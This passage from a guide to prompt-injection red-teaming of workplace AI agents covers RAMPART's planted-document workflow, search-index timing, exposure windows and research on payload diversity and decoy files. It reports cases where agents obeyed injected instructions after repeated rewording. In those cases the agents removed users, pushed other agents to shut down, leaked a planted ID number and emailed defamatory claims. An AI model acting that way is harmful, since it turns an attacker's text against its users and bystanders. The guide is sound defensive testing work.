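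A company can also test its agents with real tools and real people in a workplace that exists only for the test. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (February 2026), describes six agents set up this way with OpenClaw. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine and had lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

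The researchers deliberately kept the controls loose. Some agents had administrator rights on their machines, and the researchers disregarded OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent. They wanted to find out what could go wrong, so their results don't measure how often failures would occur.

The researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches. The one most like an attack through a planted document began when a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, later added hostile instructions. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, and a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass. But the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every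 case. It removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being told to.

People were also good at finding a second approach after the first one failed. In one test, the researchers put an invented Social Security number in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused when someone other than its owner asked for the number, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over with the number included. Other attacks failed. One agent rejected every attempt to make it broadcast a hidden payload to other agents, including one that used an image.

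The agents ran on isolated machines but could still send email and post online, so the effects spread beyond the laboratory. Ash published a post on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, that named six of the lab's researchers without their consent. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner described an invented emergency and told the agent to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed defamatory claims to its full mailing list and to other recipients. The person it accused had the name of the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, so the harm was probably slight, but Ash would have sent out a real person's name just as easily. Ash also tried to post the claims on Moltbook, and failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

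The paper's ethics statement is about who holds power over AI and does not mention consent or the protection of outsiders. A company that borrows the design should restrict outgoing mail to test addresses and block public sites before testing starts. These limits would take away very little from the test, since an attempt to send a message is enough to show that the attack worked.

This middle way can't fully show how staff would react. Shapira and colleagues report that several participants got in touch within minutes to ask about Ash's urgent email, which is encouraging. But they were AI researchers who knew that people were attacking the agents, and an accountant who isn't expecting an attack may react differently.

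### Which questions need the live store?

Choosing between a replica and the live store is easier if the company treats the store and the payload as separate risks. To learn what an agent can read, testers can question it in the live store without planting anything, as Pen Test Partners did. To learn whether a planted document would come up in a search, they can plant a harmless one that contains a marker and no instructions. If only the test accounts can open it, colleagues' agents won't retrieve it, but it will still compete in search results with every real document those accounts can read. The testers can then multiply the retrieval rate from the live store by the rate at which the agent obeys planted instructions in a replica, to estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

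The multiplication assumes that the agent treats a payload the same way in the copy and in the live store. It might not, because in the live store the agent reads the payload alongside real documents, which could make it more or less convincing. This is the best technical reason to put a payload in the live store, but it applies only after the separate tests have shown that the agent finds such documents and sometimes obeys them. Even then, the payload should have a harmless effect, such as adding a marker to the answer.

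Testing how staff respond requires real staff, but it may not require an injection. Testers can write the message that a hijacked agent would have sent and deliver it to chosen employees, as in a phishing simulation. If the company also wants to know whether its security team can trace such a message back to a planted document, testers need to run a live exercise in which they plant one with a harmless payload.

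| Test question | Least risky environment that can answer it | What the testers do there |
|---|---|---|
| **Model behaviour:** does the agent obey a payload once it has read it? | Replica with invented data, running the same model and surrounding software as the live agent | Run many trials with varied payloads and natural requests, and check what the agent did as well as what it wrote |
| **Tool limits:** can the agent send, share or delete without approval? | Replica with the real tools and the company's own settings, in a separate test tenant | Use test accounts and allow outgoing messages only to test addresses |
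| **Permissions:** what can the agent read on behalf of a particular employee? | Live store, with nothing planted | Question the agent from a test account that has an ordinary employee's access |
| **Ranking:** would the agent find a planted document among the real ones? | Live store, with a harmless document that contains only a marker | Let only test accounts open the document, and count how often ordinary requests retrieve it |
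| **Staff response:** would anyone notice and report what a hijacked agent did? | Live workplace, with no payload | Send chosen employees an imitation of the agent's message, and add a harmless payload only if defenders must trace the source |

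## How is a planted-document test run, step by step?

RAMPART, Microsoft's framework for turning red-team findings into automated tests, sets out the procedure in public code. Microsoft's *XPIA* (short for "cross-prompt injection attack") divides a test into six steps. The tester plants a payload, waits until the agent can find it, sends an ordinary request, evaluates what the agent did, cleans up, and reports the result.

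Microsoft built RAMPART mainly for engineers who are still developing an agent, but the same script can plant a file in a replica or a live store, depending on the account and folder the tester chooses. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft's incident responders have already used RAMPART in real incidents.

### Planting one file in OneDrive

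Suppose a tester wants to know whether a payload in a travel budget can make her firm's agent email figures to an outside address. She writes the payload so that any email goes to a mailbox the testers control, and gives it an ID, "travel-014". RAMPART then puts the text into a Word file.

Next she needs a surface, RAMPART's name for a place where a test can plant something. RAMPART includes one for OneDrive, and teams can write their own for other stores. She sets up the OneDrive surface with login credentials, a drive, a folder and a waiting time in seconds. When she gives it her payload, she gets back a handle, a software object that controls this one planting. Nothing is uploaded until she opens the handle, and closing it deletes the file. RAMPART closes the handle even if an error interrupts the test, though that doesn't remove any derived copies.

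Microsoft's *API Reference* includes the code for the upload. The file appears in the chosen folder as travel-014.docx, and OneDrive returns an item ID, which RAMPART logs and later uses to delete the file. If the tester doesn't choose a payload ID, RAMPART generates a 12-character one. The resulting filename is easy to find afterwards, but it doesn't look like the name of a real budget, which might affect whether the agent retrieves the file. A realistic name could match that of a file already in the folder, and the code doesn't check for this. Using an empty folder prevents the tester from overwriting a colleague's budget and then deleting it.

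Teams that write their own surface should be careful with the sample code in Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*. It saves an existing file's contents, replaces them with the payload, and restores them at the end. That works in a replica, but in a live store, a colleague who opened the file during the test would find the payload instead of its usual contents, and any changes they saved would be lost when the test restored the earlier version.

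After the upload, the OneDrive surface waits for the time the tester set. It doesn't check that the agent can find the file, so too short a wait can produce a false pass. The tester can guard against this by including a harmless invented fact in the planted document, such as the name of a hotel that appears nowhere else in the store, and then asking the agent about it in a separate session. If the agent can't answer, a safe result may only mean that it never read the payload.

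### Sending the trigger

RAMPART now opens a new session with the agent and sends the trigger, such as a request to summarise this quarter's travel spending. The trigger must be harmless because the test is meant to show what the planted document can do without help from the user. The trigger can be one request or several, and a language model can also play the user and write follow-up questions, with a default limit of five exchanges.

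One of Microsoft's own examples breaks this rule by giving the simulated user the goal of making the agent run commands. If the agent then ran one, the tester couldn't tell whether the planted document or the user had caused it.

Testers should also copy how employees write to the agent, including their vague requests, because explicit limits in the request blocked nearly all attacks of one kind in AgentRedBench.

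### Checking what the agent did

RAMPART checks the outcome with evaluators, pieces of code that each test whether one specific thing happened. A tool-call evaluator can check whether the agent used its email tool to send a message to the testers' mailbox. The recipient matters because the agent may have good reasons to send other emails.

A text evaluator searches the agent's answer for a word or pattern, and it is easy to misuse. If it searches for the attacker's address, it will also flag an answer that quotes the address to warn the user. Another of Microsoft's examples counts any answer without a phrase such as "I can't" as a successful attack, so an agent that ignored the payload and correctly summarised the budget would fail.

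A side-effect evaluator looks for events outside the agent's tool calls, such as a web request to a particular host. Testers need one to catch attacks like EchoLeak, in which the victim's browser leaked the data by loading an image.

Testers can combine these checks or ask a language model to judge the conversation. According to Microsoft's *API Reference*, the judge's verdict can vary between calls on the same evidence. Its default instructions are also to report no detection when the evidence is ambiguous, which favours the agent in an attack test.

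RAMPART then gives the run one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What it means | What the tester should check |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The evaluators found no sign of the attack's goal | Whether the agent read the planted document, and whether the evaluators could have seen the harmful action |
| **Unsafe** | An evaluator detected the goal in at least one exchange | Whether the payload caused it |
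| **Undetermined** | RAMPART could not tell, usually because it could not see enough | Whether logs from the agent or its tools can fill the gap |
| **Error** | Something else failed, such as the upload or the connection to the agent | Whether the planted file is still in the store |

A tester who sees only the agent's text can miss an action. For example, the agent might email the figures, then write a normal summary that doesn't mention the email.

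RAMPART partly addresses this problem. The team that connects it to an agent has to declare whether it can observe only text, text and tool calls, or side effects as well. If RAMPART can observe only text and has observed no tool calls, it changes a safe verdict to undetermined. A tester with access only to the agent's answers can therefore prove that an attack worked but can't get a safe verdict.

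The same protection doesn't apply when RAMPART records tool calls but not side effects. If the tester is looking for a web request that carries data to an outside site, the evaluator finds nothing because RAMPART has no record of web requests, and the verdict stays "safe". The tester needs network records before she can rely on that verdict.

A safe verdict also doesn't mean the agent was useful. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PromptGuard on an agent running a small language model. Against one kind of attack, the filter cut the hijack rate from 46% to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 32% without it. Testers should therefore also record whether the employee would have got her summary.

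### Cleaning up and writing the report

When the conversation ends, RAMPART closes the handle, deletes travel-014.docx and produces a result. According to Microsoft's *Results and Reporting*, the result includes the verdict, the full conversation, the time taken and a record of what the test planted. RAMPART can save the result to a file.

That planting record contains only the payload's ID and the name of the surface, which is enough for an engineer to repeat a test in a replica. After a live test, the security team would also need the exact folder, the item ID, the upload and deletion times, and a list of who could open the file. Without the times, it couldn't tell which colleagues' requests fell within the exposure window.

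The report can also be a derived copy. If the attack worked on real data, the saved conversation may include the figures the agent sent and any part of the payload it repeated. Testers should protect the report as carefully as the documents the agent read and keep it out of any folder the agent indexes.

### How many runs are enough?

When RAMPART repeats a test, it opens a new session for each run. Consider a rule that requires at least 80% of five runs to be safe, which means four out of five. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it passes with probability

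(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

An agent that fails in 20% of runs would pass about 74% of the time, and one that fails in 40% of runs would pass about 34% of the time. A company that relied on this rule would often approve an agent that sent out the company's data in one run out of five.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about this rule. The *Quickstart* says a group of runs passes if at least 80% are safe. But the code in the *API Reference* fails the group if any run is unsafe, so the 80% threshold only allows for runs with an error, an undetermined verdict or no result. *CI Integration* gives both rules. Under the rule in the code, the two agents would pass about 33% and 8% of the time. Testers should report which rule they used, since "passed at 80%" could mean either.

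The stricter rule is better for serious harms, but five safe runs are still weak evidence. To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be, we can ask which rate would produce n safe runs in a row only 5% of the time. That gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five safe runs, the bound is about 45%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 safe runs in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

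Each extra run in a live store also adds to the risk that a colleague's agent will retrieve the planted file, because RAMPART plants the file, waits and removes it each time. Suppose each run takes ten minutes of waiting and one minute of conversation, and the file is retrievable throughout. In the hypothetical firm described earlier, staff send five related requests an hour, each with a 5% chance of retrieving the file.

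| Safe runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time the file is in place | Chance that a colleague's request retrieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 45% | 55 minutes | 21% |
| **10** | 26% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 38% |
| **20** | 14% | 3 hours 40 minutes | 61% |
| **59** | 5% | 10 hours 49 minutes | 94% |

The tester could instead plant the file once and send all 59 requests in separate sessions. With the same invented timings, the file would be in place for 69 minutes, and the chance of a colleague retrieving it would fall to about 26%. She can also stop at the first unsafe run, which is enough to show that the attack can work. An agent that fails 20% of the time takes five runs on average to fail for the first time. Tests therefore last longest when the agent keeps passing, and it makes more sense to do those in a replica.

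All these figures assume that the runs are independent. A new session clears the conversation, but it may not clear the agent's saved memory, so one run can affect the next. A slow index can affect every run at once. If an agent obeys a payload half the times it reads it, five independent runs would all be safe only about 3% of the time. If the file also has a one-in-five chance of not being indexed during the test, the chance of five safe results rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. Sending more requests wouldn't help if none of them could retrieve the file.

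The bound also applies only to the payload and trigger the tester used. Microsoft distinguishes repeated trials of one payload from statistics about a population of payloads.

### How many documents need planting?

Testers can respond to this limitation by generating thousands of payloads with automated tools, but many of those payloads may be the same attack in different words, according to research by He and colleagues (reported in Zorz, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Help Net Security, 20 November 2026).

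He et al. compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 simulated tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B. Each tool uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write payloads, rewarding it when a payload works. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then used each collection to train the model to resist attacks, and tested each trained model on 40 new tasks with three attack methods it hadn't seen. They recorded the hijack rate for the most successful method. With reinforcement learning, this rate was 47.5% for the model trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

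Those rates are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, which used a different model or training method, but the gap was only one or two tasks in all three. Zorz adds that the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The results are therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes an agent less safe, but better evidence that a tester can't judge a collection by its size.

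To find out whether the tools were repeating themselves, He and colleagues asked a language model to describe how each working payload redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small set of basic strategies that could be combined to reproduce them. In mathematical terms, they minimised

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

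where X contains the descriptions, D the basic strategies, and Γ the amount of each strategy in each description. The ½‖X − DΓ‖² term is large when the strategies reproduce the descriptions badly. The α‖Γ‖₁ term favours solutions that use only a few strategies for each payload.

They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each tool's strategies collected so far explained attacks from a separate method. The score should keep rising if a tool keeps finding new ideas that other attackers also use. RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B, and PISmith stopped improving or declined after the first two of nine stages. Both tools had rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, which a tool can produce without changing its strategy.

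He and colleagues also built a tool that earned an extra reward for a working payload with a new strategy. Its variety score rose to about 0.60. It collected 8,299 payloads, more than either of the others, and the model trained on them with the same method had a worst-case hijack rate of 20%. This suggests that the problem was a lack of variety rather than size, though the three collections differed in other ways. The scores depend on how a language model judges whether two strategies are the same.

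The study doesn't give a number of documents to plant, since the researchers were training small models in simulated environments. But it undermines the main reason for planting many. Testers can run all their payloads in a replica, group the successful ones by strategy, and keep the most effective one from each group. If 1,000 working payloads fall into eight groups, planting all 1,000 would expose colleagues to 125 times as many documents as planting eight, without testing any more strategies.

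Wording still matters within a group: a new version of Måløy's attack got past Microsoft's fix. A determined attacker will keep rewriting a payload until it works. He and colleagues imitated this with software that made about 250 attempts per task. It succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, even against agents trained with their full method. In a live store, each rewrite would be another planted document, so testers should run this search in a replica too.

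Planting one document at a time is usually best in the live store. If several are in place, the agent may retrieve two for the same request, and the tester may not be able to tell which one it obeyed. She can start with a harmless payload that worked reliably in the replica, and remove it before trying one from another group.

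## How long does a planted document take to appear in the index, and to leave it?

In Microsoft 365, a new file on a shared site can take up to a day to reach the index. Microsoft gives no figure for how long a deleted file takes to leave it. In other systems, a deletion can take from minutes to a month, and some keep the deleted file until an administrator intervenes. A tester needs to know both delays because she can't start until the file is indexed, and it remains a risk to colleagues until it is removed from the index.

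### New files and edits in Microsoft 365

Microsoft says it indexes new files once a day on SharePoint sites that two or more people can open, and a user's own documents in near real time. It indexes edits to files already in the index immediately.

A tester who checks with her own account can misjudge when a planted document becomes available to other users' agents. Suppose she uploads a travel budget to a shared site at 9:00 and asks Copilot about it at 9:05. Copilot may find the file through her personal index, which covers content she has created or worked on, while most colleagues' agents can't find it until the next day. She should check from a second test account that has never opened the file.

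Microsoft also doesn't guarantee the daily timing. *Reindexing SharePoint Content Manually* (2024), a blog post by a SharePoint user, reports that new content used to appear in search within a few minutes, but that indexing then slowed over about six months. Microsoft had never committed to the faster speed in a service agreement. The speed may have changed again since 2024, so last month's test is only a rough guide to this month's timing.

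### Deleting or hiding a file

A deleted document may not leave the search index immediately. In *Sharepoint*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, Justin_Gaultier (2024) described a deleted file that still appeared in search results on a site with more than 50,000 documents. Another user replied that the index could take hours or days to update. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't establish how common the delay is.

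A SharePoint administrator can remove a file from search results immediately by entering its address. Microsoft calls this "only a quick fix", because the file reappears in the results after the next crawl (the indexing software's next pass through the store) unless someone has deleted it or changed its permissions. The tester should delete the file first, then have the administrator remove its address. Microsoft's instructions don't mention Copilot, so the tester still needs to check whether the agent can find the file.

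Restricted Content Discovery is a setting that hides a whole SharePoint site from company-wide search and from Copilot. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change could take more than a week to reach search and Copilot, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. The wait depends on how many items the site holds and how many other sites are changing at the same time. This delay makes the setting a poor emergency measure on a large site when a test has gone wrong.

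The setting also doesn't change permissions, and it doesn't work on OneDrive. A colleague who opened the planted file in Word could still ask Copilot to summarise it.

If an administrator has already hidden the site, Copilot won't find the planted document and the agent will look safer than it is. Files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared used to be exempt, so a tester might have found her own upload when nobody else could. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove this exemption, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reported in August that the change was rolling out.

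### Google, Glean, Azure and Amazon

A file can enter an index much faster than it leaves. Gemini Enterprise, Google's search and agent product for companies, copies some sources into its own index, which Google Cloud says is updated by incremental and full syncs. An incremental sync runs every three hours by default and collects new and changed items, but it ignores deletions. Only a full sync removes deleted items, and administrators can schedule it at intervals from three hours to seven days. If full syncs run weekly, a planted file could enter the index within hours and stay there for up to a week after the testers delete it.

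Permission changes can lag too. Incremental syncs skip data about users and groups, which syncs separately at intervals of between 30 minutes and seven days, so removing a colleague from a group may not protect him immediately. Google Cloud also documents a setup in which Gemini Enterprise reads Google Drive directly instead of copying it, and none of these intervals apply there.

Glean sells a search tool and assistant that connects to a company's other software. When a file is deleted, the original system usually notifies Glean, and Glean's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* says that the file then disappears within minutes to a few hours. If the notification is lost, the file stays until the next full crawl, which can be up to 28 days away. Glean's *Connector refresh rates* lists 28 days for SharePoint and OneDrive files and 30 days for Teams channel messages, and describes these as defaults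 rather than guarantees. Glean's support staff can remove a sensitive item immediately, and a company's own administrators can hide one. Testers should find out who can do this before they plant anything.

Some systems may never remove a deleted document from their index. Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service that developers use to build indexes for their own agents, automatically detects changed files in Azure Storage but not deleted ones, according to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*. Developers have to set up a deletion policy before the first indexing run, or the index can keep "orphan" entries whose source files are gone. In *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, lakshmi (2024) reported still getting answers from a deleted document after resetting and rerunning the indexer.

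By contrast, the same service's SharePoint indexer, which Microsoft offers as a preview, removes a deleted file on its next run. A tester therefore needs to know both the product and the connector her company uses.

Amazon Q Business, an assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks for documents to remove each time it syncs with a source. But according to AWS's *syncSchedule*, Q Business doesn't update the index periodically unless someone sets a schedule. Without one, a deleted file could stay in the index until an administrator starts a sync by hand. One way for the tester to check is to look in the console, which shows how many documents each sync deleted, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting data source connectors*.

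### Starting too soon and leaving too soon

A tester who sends her trigger before the planted file is in the index risks a false pass, and the company might then approve an agent that would have obeyed the payload.

Testers can make the opposite mistake at the end of a test. They may delete the file, see an empty folder and close the test while the index still holds the text. If an accountant asks about travel costs the next morning, her agent could retrieve the planted instructions and follow them. By then the testers have stopped monitoring, and anyone who tries to open the source file will find it gone.

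Many scripts handle the indexing delay by sleeping for a fixed time. A comment in Microsoft's sample code for RAMPART suggests ten seconds. If a site is indexed once a day and the tester uploads at a random moment, ten seconds will be long enough about once in 8,640 attempts. An hour will be enough about 4% of the time, and twelve hours about half the time. Even a full day won't be enough if the daily run is late or misses the file.

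A longer sleep also gives colleagues' agents more time to retrieve the planted file. If the file reaches the index after one hour and the script sleeps for 24, their agents can retrieve it for 23 hours before the test begins. After the test, the deletion code in Microsoft's *API Reference — Surfaces* removes the file from OneDrive without checking the index. The tester could add a second sleep after the deletion, but Microsoft doesn't publish how long a deleted file takes to leave the index.

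### Using a control document

Testers can time the index without planting a payload by moving the invented hotel name suggested earlier into a separate control document. They put the control in the folder where the planted document will go and give it the same format and permissions. It might be a short note saying that a fictional sales team stayed at the Hotel Marrowby in March. A tester can then ask the agent which hotel the team used. The question must not include the hotel's name, or the agent could repeat it without finding the file.

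Glean recommends indexing a known document and confirming that it appears in search before declaring that a new deployment works. Its developer tool can check for the document every 30 seconds for up to five minutes. A store that is indexed daily needs a much longer time limit.

The control should first go through the whole process alone:

1. Upload it, then ask the question every 15 minutes from the second test account until the agent names the hotel. Start a new session each time and keep the agent's memory switched off, so that it can't answer from an earlier conversation.
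2. Stop if the hotel hasn't appeared after two days. Look for a cause, such as a missing permission or a site hidden from Copilot. A payload test in that folder would be undetermined, whatever the agent did.
3. Once it appears, ask 20 more times to see how reliably the question finds the file.
4. Delete the file and keep asking until the agent fails to name the hotel several times in a row, with the failures spread over at least one full indexing cycle.

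The company now knows roughly how long its store takes to index a new document and to drop a deleted one, and it has not put any hostile text into the store. If the hotel still appears in search results a week after the deletion, the company can cancel the live test.

If the test goes ahead, the tester uploads a new control document along with the planted one and gives each a different marker. She waits for the control to appear before asking about the planted document's marker, because that question makes the agent read the payload. She still has to ask it, because the index could pick up one file and miss the other. After deleting both files, she repeats the final check for each.

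One failed search isn't enough, because an agent can miss a file that is still in the index. If a question finds an indexed file with probability r, the chance of k misses in a row while the file is still there is

(1 − r)ᵏ

If a vague question finds the file 30% of the time, it would miss three times in a row 34% of the time, and the tester would need nine straight misses to bring that chance below 5%. If a precise question worked in all 20 earlier attempts, we can be 95% confident that it finds the file at least 86% of the time. Three misses would then happen by chance at most 0.3% of the time. This assumes the searches are independent, which is less plausible if she sends all three within a minute.

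### Working out the exposure window

Suppose the invented firm uploads its planted document at 9:00 on Monday. It allows a day for indexing, tests from 9:00 on Tuesday and deletes the file at 9:00 on Wednesday. It assumes that the index will drop the file within another day, by 9:00 on Thursday. The worst-case exposure window is

time allowed to appear + length of the test + time to disappear = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 days

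The first day counts toward the exposure window because indexing that takes "up to a day" could finish within a minute. Colleagues' agents could then retrieve the file for nearly three days, compared with closer to two if it reaches the index just before the test. The firm should plan for three days, then replace the assumed third day with the time it measures using its control document.

The same one-day test would last much longer in some other systems. These totals exclude the time each sync or crawl takes to run.

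| System and settings | Time to appear | Time to disappear | Worst-case window |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft 365**, shared SharePoint site | Up to 1 day | 1 day assumed, no official figure | 3 days |
| **Gemini Enterprise**, copied source with a weekly full sync | Up to 3 hours | Up to 7 days | 8 days 3 hours |
| **Glean**, SharePoint files when notifications go missing | Up to 3 days, the default for its backup crawl | Up to 28 days | 32 days |
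| **Azure AI Search**, Azure Storage with no deletion policy | Next indexing run | No limit | No limit |
| **Amazon Q Business**, no sync schedule | Next manual sync | Next manual sync | No limit |

### Why not edit a file that is already indexed?

Edits to an indexed file appear immediately, so a tester may be tempted to paste a payload into the real quarterly budget, run the test in ten minutes and restore the original. The payload would stay in the index for far less than three days, and the test would be more realistic because the budget already ranks well in searches.

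But the budget ranks well because colleagues ask about it. Some will have it open, and others will be using it as a source for their own reports. A tester who plants a new file on a shared site usually has some time to notice a mistake and withdraw the file before colleagues' agents can find it. If the tester edits the budget instead, the next person to ask about it could trigger the payload. A payload that spends ten minutes in a document the whole finance department is using at quarter-end may do more harm than one that spends three days in a file nobody knows about.

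Testers can get most of the speed by using their own file. They upload a harmless placeholder, wait until it is indexed, add the payload just before the test, and replace the payload with harmless text straight afterwards. If Microsoft's timing for edits holds, the payload will be retrievable for little longer than the test. In the firm's case, that means about one day instead of three.

Each version of the planted document should have its own marker. If the agent returns the marker from the final, harmless version and can no longer find the previous one, that is better evidence that the payload has left the index than a series of failed searches. The tester should first rehearse the switch with two harmless versions, in case a supposedly immediate update takes an hour.

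## How can real users be kept from meeting the planted content?

The most reliable way is to let only test accounts open the planted document, because software applies permissions before the model reads anything. Most other precautions depend on how a model or a person reacts to text. The tester should also write the payload so that it does little if it reaches someone with no part in the test.

### How a bystander can be harmed

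Suppose the invented firm's planted travel budget is in a finance site that 300 staff can read, and its payload makes an agent email figures to the testers' mailbox. An accountant asks her agent about travel costs, and the agent retrieves the file and follows the payload. It sends the email from her account, with figures from files that she can open but the testers may not be allowed to see. If she is working on redundancies, the testers could receive a list of people who are about to lose their jobs.

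The agent might instead ignore the payload and summarise the rest of the document. The testers would record a pass, but if the budget includes an invented £40,000 sales trip, the summary may include it too, and the accountant would have no reason to doubt the figure.

People also find files by browsing. A colleague who opens the planted budget sees an ordinary budget in the usual folder and may copy its total into a forecast without using an agent.

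A scheduled agent can process the planted file even if nobody asks about it. For example, if a finance manager's agent writes a daily digest of new files, it will read the planted file because it is new, regardless of its subject.

Real data can also leak when the test goes as planned. A test account with an ordinary employee's access can read real documents, so a payload that requests sensitive information may retrieve it. If it does, the testers see information about colleagues who never triggered the payload.

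### Six retrievals in three days

The firm's staff send 40 related requests a day, each with a 5% chance of retrieving the file, and the worst-case exposure window is three days. The expected number of retrievals is

40 × 0.05 × 3 = 6

If retrievals are rare and independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of six retrievals, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁶, or about 99.8%. If the agent obeys 30% of the payloads it reads, colleagues' agents will obey this one 1.8 times on average, with about an 83% chance of at least once.

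The average of six retrievals doesn't depend on their being independent, but the 99.8% chance of at least one does. An accountant who gets an odd answer will probably ask again, and her second question may retrieve the same file. If retrievals come in groups of three, there will be two groups on average, and the chance of at least one retrieval falls to 1 − e⁻², or 86%. Fewer people would meet the payload, but each would meet it several times.

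These figures leave out scheduled agents. If the finance manager's digest runs at 6 p.m. and covers every file added that week, it will run three times between Monday morning and Thursday morning. If the file is already in the index each time, the expected total rises from six to nine.

A tester can't easily protect colleagues by choosing an obscure subject for the planted file. To keep the chance of any retrieval across the 120 requests below 1%, each request would need less than about a 1-in-12,000 chance of finding the file. The tester would need roughly 36,000 requests without a retrieval to confirm a rate that low, and a file that agents almost never find would also be a poor test.

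### Giving access only to test accounts

If the tester instead puts the file in a folder that only two test accounts can open, Copilot's permission check keeps the text from the accountant's agent. The expected number of retrievals by colleagues' agents falls from six to zero, even if the index keeps the file for a month.

The tester has to restrict the folder before she uploads the file, because later permission changes may take time to reach the index. She should also remove colleagues' access completely, not just block downloads, because in the Pen Test Partners case Copilot printed the contents of a file that SharePoint would not open.

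She can check the restriction with the harmless control document described earlier. She puts it in the restricted folder and asks about its invented hotel from a test account until the agent reliably finds it. Then she asks the same question from a third account, which has the access of an ordinary employee but can't open the folder. If the agent names the hotel even once, the restriction has failed and she should cancel the test.

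This check matters most for agents that run under their own account instead of the user's. If that account can read the whole store, the agent might retrieve the planted file for anyone who asks.

| Route of harm | File open to 300 finance staff | File open only to two test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **A colleague's agent retrieves the file** | About six times in three days | None, if the restriction works |
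| **A scheduled agent reads it** | Up to three more times | None, unless the agent runs under an account with wider access |
| **A summary repeats false facts** | Possible after any retrieval | Only if a tester or the test account's agent passes the summary on |
| **A person reads and believes the file** | Any of the 300 | Only administrators who can open every folder |
| **Real data reaches the testers** | Anything that a colleague who triggers the payload can read | Anything that the test accounts can read |

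The test account's agent can still bother colleagues by messaging them, so an administrator should block the test accounts from messaging anyone except each other and the testers' mailbox.

To limit the exposure of real data, the two accounts can have different access. One can have an ordinary finance employee's access, which the tester needs to see how a planted document ranks among the real ones. She uses that account only with harmless planted documents. The other account can open the payload and a few real but unimportant files, such as the travel policy and last year's published financial statements. The agent then reads the payload alongside real text, but has nothing confidential to leak.

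The restricted test is less realistic, partly because the tester writes the requests herself, and they may be clearer than her colleagues' requests. She can correct for this without involving her colleagues by taking 100 past requests from the search logs, removing the names, and sending them from the account with ordinary access. If five of them retrieve the harmless document, she can estimate that 5% of requests would do so, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. For a file open to all 300 staff, that would mean between 2 and 14 retrievals in three days.

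Some drawbacks of restricting a planted file to test accounts are harder to make up for. If the search engine favours files that many people have opened, a file that only two accounts can open may rank too low. Testers also can't find out what would happen if the finance director triggered the payload, because no test account should have her permissions. They can't learn whether staff would notice the attack either.

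### What research on decoy documents found

Security researchers faced a similar problem when they began planting decoy documents, such as fake tax returns or password lists, to catch thieves. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so anyone who does may be an intruder. But real people use the same file system and can open decoys by mistake.

In 2009, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, defined several properties of a good decoy. Non-interference means that legitimate users can reach their own documents as easily as they could before:

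P(user reaches a real document, with decoys) = P(user reaches it, without decoys)

Differentiability means a legitimate user who sees a decoy and a real document side by side always picks out the real one. An intruder would ideally do no better than chance. These aims conflict, and Bowen and colleagues warned that a more believable decoy is also more likely to confuse its owner.

In *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), Ben Salem and Stolfo measured how often owners touched their own decoys. The work also appears in Ben Salem's *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012). Four groups of 13 computer science students planted decoys on their own computers, and monitoring software recorded every access for about a week. In a second study, groups of ten volunteers played intruders on a laboratory computer that contained the same numbers of decoys.

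| Decoys on each computer | Accidental accesses by 13 owners | Accesses by 10 simulated intruders |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 2 | 56 |
| **20** | 6 | 71 |
| **30** | 9 | 90 |
| **40** | 24 | 96 |

With 40 decoys instead of 10, there were 12 times as many accidental accesses but only 1.7 times as many accesses by intruders. Accidental accesses per 100 decoys also rose, from 1.5 to 4.6. One student made nine of the 24 accidental accesses in the 40-decoy group, and without that student the rate would be about 3.1. The groups were too small to establish an exact relationship, but the results give testers another reason to plant very few documents.

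The students knew which files were fake. One named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he didn't know anyone called Sylvia. That name works on a personal computer, but on a shared finance site, colleagues can't rule out that Sylvia works in another office.

Accidental accesses also varied by folder. The Downloads folder had the most, with nine, though one student caused eight of them. The My Music folder came next, and Ben Salem thought the most likely cause was media players, which search for new songs and can't recognise a decoy as the owner could.

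Like the media player, a colleague's agent opens files for someone who hasn't seen them, without access to what the testers know. Restricting file permissions is the only reliable way to protect people whose agents might read the planted files, though a label can protect people who read them directly.

### Writing a payload that does little harm

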